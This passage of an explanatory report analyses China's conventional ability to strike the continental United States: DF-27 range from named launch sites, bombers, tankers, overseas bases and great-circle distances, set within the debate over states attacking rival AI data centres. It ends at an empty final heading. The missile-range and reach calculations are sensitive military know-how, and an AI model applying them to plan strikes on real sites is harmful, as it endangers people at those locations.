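# China's limited conventional options for striking the continental United States

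## What counts as a conventional strike, and why AI data centres raise the question

China has few ways to strike the continental United States with conventional weapons, meaning those without nuclear, chemical or biological warheads. It has hundreds of missiles that can carry a nuclear warhead to North America, but almost all of its conventional missiles have shorter ranges, suited to a war over Taiwan or attacks on American bases in the western Pacific. The one land-based exception is the DF-27, which the Pentagon listed in December 2025 as a conventional weapon in service with a maximum range of 8,000 km, enough to reach Alaska, Hawaii and some of the 48 adjoining states. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, says the states within range are in the northwest. China's current bombers fall well short of the American mainland, and its submarines are at most beginning to receive conventional cruise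 missiles.

Until recently, analysts could assume that any Chinese missile able to reach North America was nuclear. That assumption no longer holds, and since 2025 strategists have debated in print whether rival states would sabotage, or even bomb, each other's largest AI data centres. Much of that debate depends on missile range, because a threat to strike a data centre in Texas carries little weight if the missile cannot reach it.

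### Warheads and the missiles that carry them

A missile's warhead and its manner of flight are separate matters. The same rocket can often carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and analysts call such a type dual-capable. Erickson (2025), in *China’s DF-27 Conventional ICBM & ASBM*, counts three Chinese families with both nuclear-capable and conventional variants: the DF-21, the DF-26 and the DF-27. ("DF" stands for Dongfeng, "east wind".)

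A ballistic missile burns its rocket motors early in the flight and then coasts along a high arc to the target. *Golden Dome for America*, a chart from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, says a traditional ballistic missile is guided only while its motors burn (DIA, 2025). At full range the flight takes 20 minutes or more. A cruise missile flies through the air under engine power the whole way, usually low, and can turn often. Most cruise missiles travel at about the speed of an airliner, so a long flight takes hours.

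A hypersonic glide vehicle combines features of both. A rocket lifts and releases it, and it then glides at more than five times the speed of sound for at least half the distance to the target, at an altitude of between 15 and 50 km by DIA's definition. Erickson points out that every ballistic missile is also hypersonic for part of its flight. The glide vehicle adds the ability to manoeuvre, which makes its path harder to predict and the weapon harder to intercept.

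The circular error probable (CEP) measures a weapon's accuracy as the radius around the aim point within which half of its shots land. With a CEP of 100 metres, the other half land farther out, some perhaps much farther. A nuclear warhead destroys its target even if it misses by 100 metres, but a conventional one may not.

### Range, radius and reach

Analysts classify ballistic missiles by range. The table below uses the classes of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), as reprinted in Dunham (2020). The Chinese examples come from the list of fielded conventional weapons in *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), the annual report to Congress from the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. The totals come from *Statement by Director, Defense Intelligence Agency Lt. Gen. James Adams*, given to a House subcommittee in 2026.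 They are for the Rocket Force, the branch of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) that operates China's land-based missiles.

| Class | Range | Fielded conventional types | Rocket Force total, 2025 (nuclear and conventional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range | 300 to under 1,000 km | DF-11A, DF-15, DF-16 | about 900 |
| Medium-range | 1,000 to under 3,000 km | DF-17, DF-21 | about 1,300 |
| Intermediate-range | 3,000 to under 5,500 km | DF-26 | about 550 |
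| Intercontinental (ICBM) | 5,500 km and above | DF-27 | about 400 |

Nearly nine in ten of these missiles belong to classes that cannot cross the Pacific to the 48 states. The remaining 400 are ICBMs, which DIA describes as typically nuclear-armed. Adams gave no separate figure for the DF-27. Calling that missile "intercontinental" slightly overstates its range, which the Pentagon gives as 5,000 to 8,000 km. The low end is below the ICBM threshold, and the high end is modest for an ICBM.

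Aircraft need a different measure because they normally have to return to base. Combat radius is the distance an aircraft can fly to carry out its task and still return. Total reach adds the range of the missile it fires. The Pentagon gives the H-6, China's bomber in service, a combat radius of about 3,500 km and a total reach of 4,000 to 5,500 km with land-attack missiles. At the upper figure, the missile would fly about 2,000 km after release. The Pentagon notes that payload, flight profile and aerial refuelling all change these numbers.

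Press reports often give only an aircraft's range, which can mislead. The Washington Times (2026) reported a range of about 6,000 miles (9,700 km) for the H-20, a stealth bomber China is developing. If that is the total distance the aircraft can fly on its fuel, its combat radius is less than half that.

The range of a missile on a submarine or surface ship is measured from the vessel's position. DIA notes that missiles on any mobile launcher can penetrate farther if the crew risks moving closer. How close a Chinese vessel could get to the United States therefore matters as much as how far its missile can fly.

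All these distances are great-circle distances, the shortest routes over the Earth's surface. On a flat map, the route from northeastern China to Seattle bends far north towards the Bering Sea. A weapon therefore needs much less range to reach Alaska than to reach California.

### The homeland and the 48 states

American officials use several names for the territory at risk, and these names cover different areas. "The homeland" includes Alaska and Hawaii. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory's style guide, under *contiguous United States, continental United States, and CONUS*, says "continental United States" strictly means 49 states, including Alaska, and warns that writers mix up the terms. The Defense Department's dictionary, as quoted by The IT Law Wiki, defines the continental United States more narrowly as the American territory between Canada and Mexico, which means the 48 adjoining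 states and Washington, D.C. This narrower definition is the relevant one for data centres because the large AI sites are in that area.

How serious the threat appears depends on which part of the United States a source says China can strike. In March 2025 Reuters summarised the intelligence agencies' yearly assessment as finding that China can hit the United States with conventional weapons, without specifying where. A year later, in *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot* (2026), the head of the command responsible for defending North America told senators that China had begun to field a conventional ICBM with the range to strike Alaska. *China develops missile to target planes thousands of kilometres away* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, repeats the figure of 8,000 km for the DF-27 and mentions only Hawaii. These statements can all be true, but a missile that reaches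 only as far as Alaska does not add to the threat against Virginia.

The *Annual Threat Assessment* (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) puts the current missile threat to the U.S. homeland at more than 3,000 missiles and projects more than 16,000 by 2035. These totals combine missiles from several countries, with both nuclear and conventional payloads, so they do not show how many Chinese conventional missiles can reach the 48 contiguous states.

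### What an AI site is, and why anyone would attack one

An AI site is a large data centre campus that a company uses to train or run advanced AI models. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and running a model means using it to respond to users. Both require many specialised chips and the electricity and cooling to support them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains why this hardware matters strategically. Leading AI companies spend most of their money on computing, and most of the world's AI computing sits in large data centres. The amount of computing behind a model also closely tracks its ability, with a correlation above 95% with scores on standard tests. Unlike algorithms and data, which can cross a border in seconds, a data centre stays in one place and is visible to satellites. The paper considers burying data centres a poor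 way to protect them, estimating that construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

A state might attack a rival's AI data centres because it feared what the rival could do with the AI developed there. The U.S. Intelligence Community calls China the most capable competitor to the United States in AI and expects it to seek the lead by 2030. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state's rivals would wait if it came close to "superintelligence", an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. There is a precedent from the early 1960s, when American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb.

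Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is that states can deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. The sabotage would escalate from espionage to covert tampering, then to open cyberattacks, and finally to physical strikes on data centres or their power plants. Physical strikes would come late in this sequence, just short of wider war, and the three writers think they would probably be unnecessary.

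They also write that above-ground data centres cannot currently be defended from hypersonic missiles. Even if that is right, the attacker still needs a missile that can reach them. The United States has many ways to strike deep inside China, but China has far fewer ways to strike deep inside the United States. This imbalance matters because mutual deterrence requires each side to be able to threaten the other.

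### Where the evidence comes from

Nearly all public information about Chinese missile ranges comes from the American government. The Pentagon's annual report is the fullest source, but its information is dated by the time it is published. The 2025 edition appeared that December and mostly describes 2024. The intelligence agencies' assessment is more current and more hedged, with frequent use of "probably" and "almost certainly". DIA's chart shows missile paths from notional launch points and gives rounded inventory figures.

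DIA issued its chart to show what Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, would have to stop. Adams spoke at a budget hearing, and Guillot asked senators to keep investing in defensive technology. This context doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to notice when an official whose job is to warn about a threat describes it narrowly, as Guillot did with Alaska.

Official Chinese data are limited. Beijing announced a military budget of $253 billion for 2025, but Adams put the real figure between $325 billion and $400 billion because the announced one leaves out items such as subsidies to arms companies. Chinese military writing also tends to be indirect. Erickson quotes a 2020 textbook for senior PLA officers which predicts that conventional missiles capable of "rapid global precision attacks" will become important to major powers, but does not name a Chinese one. He also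 notes that in 2022 the Pentagon drew on official Chinese writings to describe a class of missile with ranges of 5,000 to 8,000 km, the same range it now gives the DF-27. The 8,000 km figure could therefore be the upper limit of that class rather than an estimate of how far the DF-27 can fly.

Independent trackers are of limited help. The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, compiles what it calls the best-known public estimates of range for each country's ballistic missiles, but omits cruise missiles. Journalists sometimes add new information, but outsiders cannot check it. Bloomberg, for example, relied on a single unnamed person with direct knowledge of Chinese programmes. Counts also differ. The Straits Times gives the Pentagon's figure for China's ground-launched cruise missiles in 2024 as 300, while Adams put it at 400.

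Reports that repeat the same claim can be mistaken for independent confirmation. The Tribune's account of the DF-27 quotes Erickson, who was interpreting one row of a Pentagon table. In January 2026 the Chinese web portal china.com published *东风27已经进入战备值班 美航母正式退出太平洋？* (2026), which has a headline saying the DF-27 is already on combat duty. The article relays an American outlet, *The National Interest*, so it is not independent confirmation from the Chinese side.

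### "Could reach", "has fielded" and "would use"

Whether a weapon "could reach" the continental United States depends on its range and launch point, so the claim can be true of a weapon that exists only as a prototype. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress that the H-20 is "intended to hold the continental United States at risk", according to The Washington Times. That statement describes the purpose of the design and does not show that China has an operational squadron.

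"Has fielded" means that military units hold the weapon and can operate it. A parade is weak evidence of this because, as Adams noted, China's September 2025 parade mixed fielded weapons with ones still in development. American officials have made the claim with varying confidence. In May 2025 DIA judged that China "may have deployed" a conventional glide vehicle able to reach Alaska. By December the Pentagon had listed the DF-27 in a table of fielded weapons, and in March 2026 Guillot said China "has begun to field" a conventional ICBM. Guillot was more cautious about cruise missiles than DIA had been. DIA said China was beginning to field them for use against Alaska, Hawaii and the West Coast, whereas Guillot expected conventional sea- and air-launched ones "in the coming years".

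A table of missile ranges cannot show whether China would use conventional weapons against the continental United States, because that depends on its intentions. The Pentagon's preface places China's military focus on the First Island Chain, the line of islands from Japan to the Malay Peninsula. General Guillot's statement describes a Russian doctrine of conventional cruise missile strikes on North American critical infrastructure, meant to break political will and end a war on Moscow's terms. Guillot cites no such doctrine for China, only a search for ways to deter and retaliate without using nuclear weapons.

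## Why the United States can reach China more easily than China can reach the United States

American forces can attack China from positions already across the Pacific. They can fly from Japan or Guam, refuel over the ocean, or launch from carriers and submarines already in the western Pacific. A Chinese aircraft heading for California has to start from China, because China has no airfields in between.

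### How far each side has to go

The great-circle distance *d* between two places follows from their latitudes and longitudes:

d = R × arccos(sin φ₁ sin φ₂ + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ cos Δλ)

R is the Earth's mean radius, 6,371 km. φ₁ and φ₂ are the two latitudes, Δλ is the difference in longitude, and the arccosine must be in radians. The formula treats the Earth as a perfect sphere, so the distances it gives can be off by up to about half a percent.

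Guam, an American territory with a major air base, is roughly 3,100 km from Shanghai. This is the great-circle distance between Guam at 13.5° N, 144.8° E and Shanghai at 31.2° N, 121.5° E.

Los Angeles lies at 34.1° N, 118.2° W, which is 120.3° of longitude from Shanghai across the Pacific. The terms are now 0.290 and −0.357, which sum to −0.067. The arccosine is about 1.638 radians, so the distance is roughly 10,400 km, more than three times as far.

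Airfield location alone can determine whether an aircraft can reach its target. An aircraft with the H-6's combat radius of about 3,500 km could fly from Guam to Shanghai and back without refueling, but from Shanghai it would have to turn back a third of the way to Los Angeles. Even with the H-6's longest total reach, 5,500 km, it would fall about 4,900 km short of Los Angeles.

### Bombers, tankers and bases

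Aerial tankers refuel other aircraft in flight. For American aircraft, the table below uses the *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026), a yearly assessment by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and a broader tanker count from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The count of American bases comes from *U.S. Overseas Basing* (Nicastro and Tilghman, 2024), a Congressional Research Service report. The Chinese numbers are less certain and come from the Lowy Institute; National Security Journal's *China's New Strategic H-20 Stealth Bomber Has a Message*; and MiGFlug's *China’s YY-20 Tankers* (2026), a blog post that relays 2026 figures from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London.

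| | United States | China | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 139 | 234 to 239 | Heritage Foundation; MiGFlug; National Security Journal |
| Aerial tankers | 466 in the Air Force, more than 550 in all services | about 35 to 40 | Heritage Foundation; Lowy Institute; MiGFlug |
| Overseas bases | at least 128, in at least 51 countries | 2 | Nicastro and Tilghman; MiGFlug |

Aerial refueling matters more to this difference in reach than fleet size, since China has about 100 more bombers than the United States. All three American types (78 B-52s, 42 B-1Bs and 19 B-2s) can refuel in the air. The only Chinese variant that can is the H-6N, and China has roughly 20 of those, according to MiGFlug.

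The United States has more than ten times as many tanker aircraft as China by either of two estimates. Lowy counts about 35 Chinese tankers, including converted H-6 bombers and old Russian Il-78s. The IISS counts about 40 from the YY-20 family alone, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or out of date.

Lowy illustrates what such a fleet makes possible with the B-2 missions after the September 11 attacks in 2001, when the bombers took off from the continental United States and flew for 44 hours over Afghanistan without landing. China's nearest equivalent is much more modest. MiGFlug reports that in August 2026, six J-16 fighters flew more than 6,000 km to an exercise in Egypt in nearly nine hours, with a YY-20A refuelling them on the way. The Pentagon gives the J-16 a combat radius of about 1,000 km, so the tanker made a large difference. But this was a one-way peacetime flight to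 a friendly airfield.

Nicastro and Tilghman count only bases outside the United States and its territories, which excludes Guam and Hawaii. *U.S. Defense Infrastructure in the Indo-Pacific* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) counts at least 66 significant American defence sites in that region. Other counts are far higher, mostly because they define a base differently. MiGFlug, for example, cites about 750 sites worldwide.

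China's two overseas bases are in Djibouti, on the Horn of Africa, and at Ream in Cambodia. Neither brings Chinese aircraft closer to North America. The runway at Djibouti is about 400 metres long, too short for the Y-20, the transport aircraft on which China builds its newer tankers.

China may add more bases. The Department of War names 20 countries where China has "likely considered" basing forces, and Cuba is the only one in the Americas. The department reports no agreement with Havana and judges that the PLA is probably most interested in the Malacca Strait, the Strait of Hormuz and other parts of Africa and the Middle East. Gabon's president has confirmed Chinese interest in a base on the Gulf of Guinea. In May 2026 the general in charge of American forces in Africa told Congress that a Chinese base on the continent's Atlantic coast would be a direct threat to the homeland. For aircraft,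 distance alone doesn't support that claim, since by the formula above Gabon's capital is about 9,700 km from Washington, D.C., hardly closer than Shanghai is to Los Angeles. A base there would matter more for warships, which could resupply in the Atlantic.

### How the advantages combine

Each of these assets makes the others more useful. A tanker that takes off from Guam or Japan burns less fuel getting to the refueling point, so it has more left for other aircraft. A bomber that can count on a tanker can take off with less fuel and more weapons. A forward runway or a tanker squadron extends the reach of every aircraft that can use it, including fighters that couldn't cross an ocean unaided.

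A round trip from Shanghai to a point 2,000 km short of Los Angeles, about where a bomber would release a long-range cruise missile, is roughly 16,900 km. An aircraft with the H-6's combat radius carries enough fuel for about 7,000 km. Tankers would have to supply fuel for the remaining 9,900 km, more than half the flight, and they would also have to take off from China and return there. Those that flew farthest would need refueling themselves. A fleet of 35 or 40 tankers could therefore support far fewer bombers at that distance than one might expect from its size, and China also wants those tankers for its fighters and surveillance aircraft nearer home.

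Aircraft carriers give the United States mobile forward bases. American law requires the Navy to keep at least 11 of them, while China has three. The newest, *Fujian*, entered service in November 2025, and as of early September 2026 MiGFlug could find no confirmed report of it passing the First Island Chain. *Liaoning* went farther in June 2025, becoming the first Chinese carrier to cross the second island chain, which runs from Japan through Guam, but that chain is still less than halfway to California. China also has only two of the large support ships that keep a carrier group supplied far from port. Keeping one support ship on station at all times takes about three, since another will be in transit and another under repair.

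American submarines can also get within range of China without foreign permission. All of them are nuclear-powered, so they can cross the Pacific submerged without refuelling. They are also quiet enough to fire cruise missiles from waters where a surface ship would be in great danger. To strike the United States in the same way, a Chinese submarine would have to cross the Pacific, away from its bases and past American and allied sensors.

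### Why China built a force for its own region

China's conventional forces lack the range to reach North America largely because Beijing built them for a war over Taiwan. The Department of War describes a Taiwan conflict involving the United States as the most demanding one the PLA plans for. Taiwan is less than 200 km from the mainland, and the nearest important American bases are on Okinawa, a little over 600 km from the Chinese coast. To win such a war, China would need to hit the island and then the bases and ships from which the United States would defend it, neither of which requires a bomber that can reach California.

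China's conventional missile force first focused on Taiwan and later extended its reach. China set up a rocket force for nuclear weapons in 1966, but according to Erickson it began adding conventional missiles only in the early 1990s, after PLA officers saw American precision weapons used in the 1990–91 Gulf War. The core of the first conventional ballistic missile brigade formed in 1991 with the short-range DF-15, and the brigade was formally in service by 1993. The 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis then gave the build-up the lasting purpose of being able to take the island while keeping American forces away.

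Most of the early missiles could reach Taiwan but not Okinawa. *The Emergence of an Air and Space Superpower*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, describes how China replaced them with more accurate, longer-range missiles that can reach American and Japanese bases on Okinawa. Other missiles with even longer ranges can reach Guam. Much of this firepower remains in the Eastern Theater Command, the regional headquarters responsible for Taiwan.

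In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned both conventional and nuclear ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. China never signed, and Erickson writes that it went on to build the world's largest arsenal of conventional ground-launched missiles in that range. By some estimates, its conventional ballistic missiles outnumber its nuclear ones by about seven to one.

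The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty explains why the United States had no land-based mid-range missiles better than it explains why China built them. China had its own reasons to want these missiles, since they cover Taiwan, Japan and Guam. The treaty did not cover missiles on aircraft or ships, so the United States kept its long-range firepower on those platforms, which can cross an ocean, while China put its money into launchers on its own soil. The United States left the treaty in 2019, and by 2024 it had sent mid-range missiles to the Philippines over loud Chinese objections. American reach into China is therefore growing through land-based missiles, the one category it used to lack.

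Even China's new tankers suit regional operations. Lowy argues that China needs to push its aircraft past the first and perhaps the second island chain to stop help from reaching Taiwan, and does not need to copy the American missions of 2001. The newest model can probably double as a transport, which would also help China move troops around its own large territory.

### Is the gap closing?

There is a good case that the American advantage is shrinking, partly because the forward bases that put American aircraft within reach of China are also exposed to Chinese missiles. The Department of War judges that Chinese strikes would probably be effective out to 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles (about 2,800 to 3,700 km) from the mainland. Guam, 3,100 km from Shanghai, is inside that range, and every American base in Japan is much closer.

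American bases abroad are vulnerable to attack. Inkstick's *Are US Military Bases Overseas Crucial Assets or Risky Liabilities* cites reports of damage to the American naval base in Bahrain and other sites in the Gulf during the 2026 war with Iran. Using foreign bases also requires the host's consent. Italy and Spain refused access to American aircraft involved in that war, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and some hosts in Asia might not agree to join a war over Taiwan.

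The American force also has weaknesses. The KC-135, which makes up about four fifths of the Air Force's tankers, is on average more than 62 years old. GAO, Congress's auditor, has examined shortages of spare parts for it. An editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *2026 Almanac* (2026) calls the shrinking number of aircraft the service's biggest problem after readiness, and criticizes planned spending on new ones for rising only 2%, less than inflation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) argues that the United States has run its stock of weapons down so far that it can no longer deter an attack on Taiwan.

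China, by contrast, is buying quickly. In December 2026 a Washington consultancy found that China's yearly spending on military equipment had overtaken America's, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. Kadidal's *China expanding YY-20 aerial refueller fleet* reports one YY-20A tanker in service in early 2022, four by the end of that year and at least eight soon after. The fleet now numbers about 40. Lowy projects more than 100 Chinese tankers within ten years, which is probably an upper estimate because it effectively counts every new Y-20B as a tanker. The Department of War also expects China to aim for nine carriers by 2035.

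Nearly all of this evidence, however, concerns the western Pacific. It suggests that American forces would have a harder time operating near China, not that Chinese forces could operate near the United States. Even with a hundred tankers, China would have less than a fifth as many as the United States has now, and it would have no airfield to use on the far side of the ocean.

The DF-27 is the main exception, because a missile needs neither a tanker nor a forward base. In the Institute of Geoeconomics' *China's long-range DF-27 missiles are a game changer*, Rintaro Inoue argues that China fielded it because of this asymmetry. In his account, neither China's regional missiles nor its nuclear weapons were enough to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. The regional missiles made the western Pacific dangerous, but Washington kept its forces there and began developing longer-range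 missiles with its allies. Nuclear weapons were too drastic a threat to be very credible. Neither could stop American bombers and tankers flying from Hawaii and the continental United States. A conventional missile that could hit the tankers' home bases would give China a way to do so. Inoue thinks even delaying the American response might be enough if Taiwan and Japan could not hold out for long on their own.

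This is plausible, and it fits the numbers above, since the tankers make the long-range bombers so useful. But it is an inference from the missile's range, and Inoue cites no Chinese document that gives this as the reason. The DF-27 also comes in an anti-ship version, so China may have wanted it at least as much for attacking carriers far out in the Pacific. Inoue's statement that the missile can reach California is also too broad. Los Angeles is more than 8,300 km from even the easternmost tip of China, so at the stated maximum range of 8,000 km, only the north of the state could be within reach.

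Inoue also recognises that the plan could backfire. Americans may hesitate to fight for Taiwan or Japan if their own cities and bases are at risk. But if conventional missiles hit American soil, Americans would be fighting in their own defence, and Washington might intervene more readily.

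## China's long-range missiles: the nuclear force and the conventional DF-27

China has several missiles that can reach most or all of the 48 contiguous states, and on the public evidence all of them are nuclear-armed. The DF-27 is the only conventional missile China can fire at those states from its own soil. At its stated maximum range of 8,000 km, it can reach Seattle from China's far northeast, but from most of the country it cannot reach any of the 48 states.

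### The nuclear missiles

The fullest public count of China's nuclear missiles is the Nuclear Notebook, which researchers at the Federation of American Scientists write for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) counts 475 land-based launchers for missiles that can reach the 48 contiguous states. Each launcher is a silo or a truck that carries and fires one missile. The table below gives these figures and adds the submarine-launched JL-3.

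| Missile | Launchers | Range (km) | Warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-5A | 6 | 12,000 | 1 |
| DF-5B | 12 | 13,000 | up to 5 |
| DF-5C | 5, entering service | 13,000 | 1 |
| DF-31A and DF-31AG | 104 | 11,200 | 1 |
| DF-31B | 320 | 12,000 | 1 |
| DF-41 | 28 | 12,000 | up to 3 |
| DF-61 | unknown | 12,000 | unknown |
| JL-3 | 72, on six submarines | 9,000 to 10,000 | 1 |

The DF-5, the oldest of these, burns liquid fuel and sits in silos. China is increasing the number of those silos from 18 to 48. The DF-31 family burns solid fuel, which allows a quicker launch. Its first version flew about 7,200 km, not far enough to reach the 48 states, and China has retired it. The DF-31A and DF-31AG travel on trucks and can reach most of the 48 states from most of the areas where China deploys them.

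The DF-31B accounts for two thirds of the 475 land-based launchers because China has built 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles in its northern deserts since 2020. In September 2024, according to the Department of War, China launched an unarmed DF-31B from Hainan, an island province in the far south, and it flew about 11,000 km before landing near French Polynesia. This was China's first ICBM launch into the Pacific since 1980.

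Many of the new silos may still be empty. The Pentagon judges that China has likely loaded more than 100 of them. Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread loading in images from several commercial satellite companies, though they accept that they could have missed it. They estimate that just over 300 of the 475 launchers have missiles. They also report the Pentagon's totals of 550 ICBM launchers and 400 missiles. Some silos have had faulty lids, which the Pentagon blames on corruption in procurement. In April and May 2024, more than 30 silos in one field were under camouflage covers, probably for repairs.

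Two of the newer names come from the September 2025 parade in Beijing. The DF-61 appeared on a launcher that looked identical to the DF-41's, so it may be a modified DF-41. Another vehicle carried a canister marked "DF-31BJ". Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, thinks the J stands for *jing* ("well"), the PLA's word for a silo. If so, the DF-31B is probably the missile going into the desert silos.

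The JL-3 covers less of the United States than the land-based missiles because its reach depends on where the submarine is. By the great-circle formula given earlier, Seattle is about 8,600 km from the Bohai Sea, the gulf east of Beijing, but about 11,100 km from Hainan, the home base of all six submarines. Kristensen and colleagues conclude that a JL-3 could hit the northwestern states from China's northern waters but not from the South China Sea. To reach Washington, D.C., the submarine would have to sail past northeastern Japan. Since May 2025, satellite images have periodically shown one of the submarines at a northern base, but it is still unclear why.

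China could not use any of these missiles to destroy a building in the United States without starting a nuclear war. It stores most of its warheads apart from the missiles in peacetime and pledges never to use nuclear weapons first. American officials doubt that China would keep this pledge if it were losing a war over Taiwan, but even they do not describe these missiles as tools for a limited conventional attack.

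### How the Pentagon's account of the DF-27 changed

Over five editions, the Pentagon's annual report went from describing the DF-27 as in development to describing it as in service. The summary below follows Erickson, who traced the changes in wording, but relies on Kristensen and colleagues for the 2024 edition's view that the missile might already be deployed.

| Edition | Description of the DF-27 |
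|---|---|
| 2021 | A "long-range" ballistic missile in development |
| 2022 | Still in development; Chinese writings give this class of missile a range of 5,000 to 8,000 km |
| 2023 | Similar wording |
| 2024 | May have a glide vehicle, as well as conventional land-attack, conventional anti-ship and nuclear payloads; may be deployed |
| 2025 | A fielded conventional ICBM with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 km, for use against land targets and ships |

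The 2025 entry is one row of a table on page 85, under the heading "Fielded Conventional Strike". Erickson calls it the first explicit confirmation that China has deployed the missile, that the missile counts as an ICBM and that it has an anti-ship version. He says the entry also makes China the first country publicly assessed to have a conventional ICBM in service.

Earlier editions treated the DF-27 as straddling the line between intermediate-range missiles and ICBMs, but the 2025 edition classified it as an ICBM. The range figures are the same as in 2022, so the new label doesn't reflect a longer estimated range. The word "fielded" is the more important change.

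Other evidence suggests that China had the missile in service before the Pentagon said so publicly. American intelligence judged in a February 2023 assessment, which later leaked, that China had probably fielded land-attack and anti-ship versions "in limited numbers in 2022". In May 2023 the *South China Morning Post*, citing a Chinese military source, reported that the DF-27 had entered service in 2019. Chinese state media had broadcast a video in June 2021 that was rumoured to show the DF-27. The missile in the video looked like a DF-26 with a cone-shaped glide vehicle on top, much as the DF-17 looks like a DF-16 with one.

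The leaked material also described a February 2023 flight test in which a DF-27 glide vehicle flew about 2,100 km in around 12 minutes. That is an average of about 2.9 km per second, or eight to ten times the speed of sound. The leak described the vehicle as developmental, which seems to conflict with the judgement that China had fielded the missile the year before. China may have first fielded the missile with an ordinary warhead while it was still testing the glide vehicle, but neither document confirms this.

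In 2026, pictures appeared in China of a new launcher that observers believed was for the DF-27. One video showed three vehicles, said to be these launchers, driving through a city south of Beijing. The images are weak evidence on their own, but they fit the Pentagon's claim better than the possibility that the missile exists only as a prototype.

The Pentagon had not published its 2026 report by early December 2026. The previous edition came out on 23 December, so a new edition may soon supersede page 85.

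### Conventional or dual-capable?

In the Nuclear Notebook, by contrast, Kristensen and colleagues wrote in mid-2026 that China "is also developing" the DF-27, which they call dual-capable. They use the American designation CSS-X-24, in which the X marks a missile not yet in service. They assign the missile no warheads and leave it out of their table of Chinese nuclear forces.

The two sources disagree less about the DF-27's purpose than their labels suggest. The Notebook considers a conventional role more likely because China already has many longer-range nuclear missiles that cover everything between 5,000 and 8,000 km away, so a nuclear DF-27 would add little. It cites the Pentagon's table in support but warns that reporting on the missile is "highly unclear".

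The Pentagon's table does not rule out a nuclear version of the DF-27. Korda explains that the 2025 edition changed its format to concentrate on new information, so it omits many older judgements without withdrawing them. For example, it does not mention China's missile submarines, though China still has them. The 2024 statement that the DF-27 may have a nuclear payload probably still stands too. If so, an American commander who saw a DF-27 coming could not be sure whether it carried a nuclear or conventional warhead.

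The disagreement over whether the missile is in service is harder to settle. The Pentagon has access to intercepted communications and human sources, while the Notebook relies heavily on satellite pictures and published documents. The Notebook also warns that government estimates can lean towards the worst case and that reports can build on one another without the reader noticing. But three American statements now support the view that it is in service: the leaked assessment of 2023, the Pentagon's table of 2025 and General Guillot's testimony of March 2026 that China has begun to field a conventional ICBM. All three come from one government, so they aren't fully independent. Still, most likely China has some DF-27s in service and the Notebook's "developing" reflects caution or older information.

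### Where 8,000 km reaches

The places a DF-27 can reach depend on where in China it is launched. The table gives great-circle distances from eight places in China to three American cities, rounded to the nearest 100 km. Those in bold are within 8,000 km.

| Launch place | Anchorage, Alaska | Honolulu, Hawaii | Seattle, Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's eastern tip | **4,700** | **6,600** | **7,000** |
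| China's northern tip | **4,900** | **7,400** | **7,200** |
| Jilin City, central Jilin province | **5,500** | **7,300** | **7,800** |
| Tonghua, southern Jilin province | **5,800** | **7,300** | 8,000 (just over) |
| Zhuozhou, south of Beijing | **6,400** | 8,200 | 8,700 |
| Changzhi, Shanxi province | **6,900** | 8,500 | 9,200 |
| Luoyang, Henan province | **7,100** | 8,700 | 9,400 |
| Leping, Jiangxi province | **7,400** | 8,400 | 9,600 |

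Anchorage is within range from every place in the table. Seattle is within range only from the northeast, and Tonghua is a borderline case because its calculated distance to Seattle is 8,035 km, and treating the Earth as a perfect sphere can introduce an error of 35 km. The most favourable launch place is China's eastern tip, on the Russian border near Khabarovsk. From there, a missile with a range of 8,000 km could also reach San Francisco, about 7,800 km away, but not Salt Lake City, about 8,100 km away, or Los Angeles.

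The northwestern states are harder to reach from China's known missile bases than the DF-27's maximum range implies. Kristensen and colleagues list about 45 brigades and mark two, with question marks, as possibly having the DF-27. One is at Leping, where a new launcher appeared in 2025, though that brigade may have the DF-31AG instead. The other is near Changzhi, at a base that China completed in 2022 and that may hold the DF-26. A DF-27 fired from either place would fall well short of Seattle. Honolulu, 8,400 to 8,500 km away, would also be out of range.

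China has missile brigades in the northeast. The Notebook places one at Jilin City and another at Tonghua, but it lists the first with the nuclear DF-31AG and the second with the DF-17, a shorter-range conventional missile.

Guillot told the Senate about a conventional ICBM that could strike Alaska. Alaska is the only American state within range of a DF-27 at Leping or Changzhi. He may have had other reasons for naming only Alaska, but his statement is consistent with the Pentagon's range figure of 8,000 km if the missiles are in central or southern China.

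DF-27 launchers travel by road, so a brigade could fire from somewhere other than its garrison. China could move launchers to the northeast before a war or build a base there. In a straight line, Tonghua is about 1,250 km from Changzhi and 1,600 km from Leping, and the launchers would have to go somewhat beyond Tonghua to have Seattle comfortably in range. They would need support vehicles, spare missiles and places to hide. American satellites might notice the move and give Washington some warning, which Beijing might want if it were making a threat. Missiles fired from the northeast at Seattle would also cross the Russian Far East, so Russia would detect them.

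All these calculations assume that the DF-27 can fly 8,000 km. With a range of 5,000 km, the lower figure in the Pentagon's table, it could reach Anchorage only from the extreme north and east of China, and it could not reach Hawaii or the contiguous 48 states from anywhere in the country.

### What is not public

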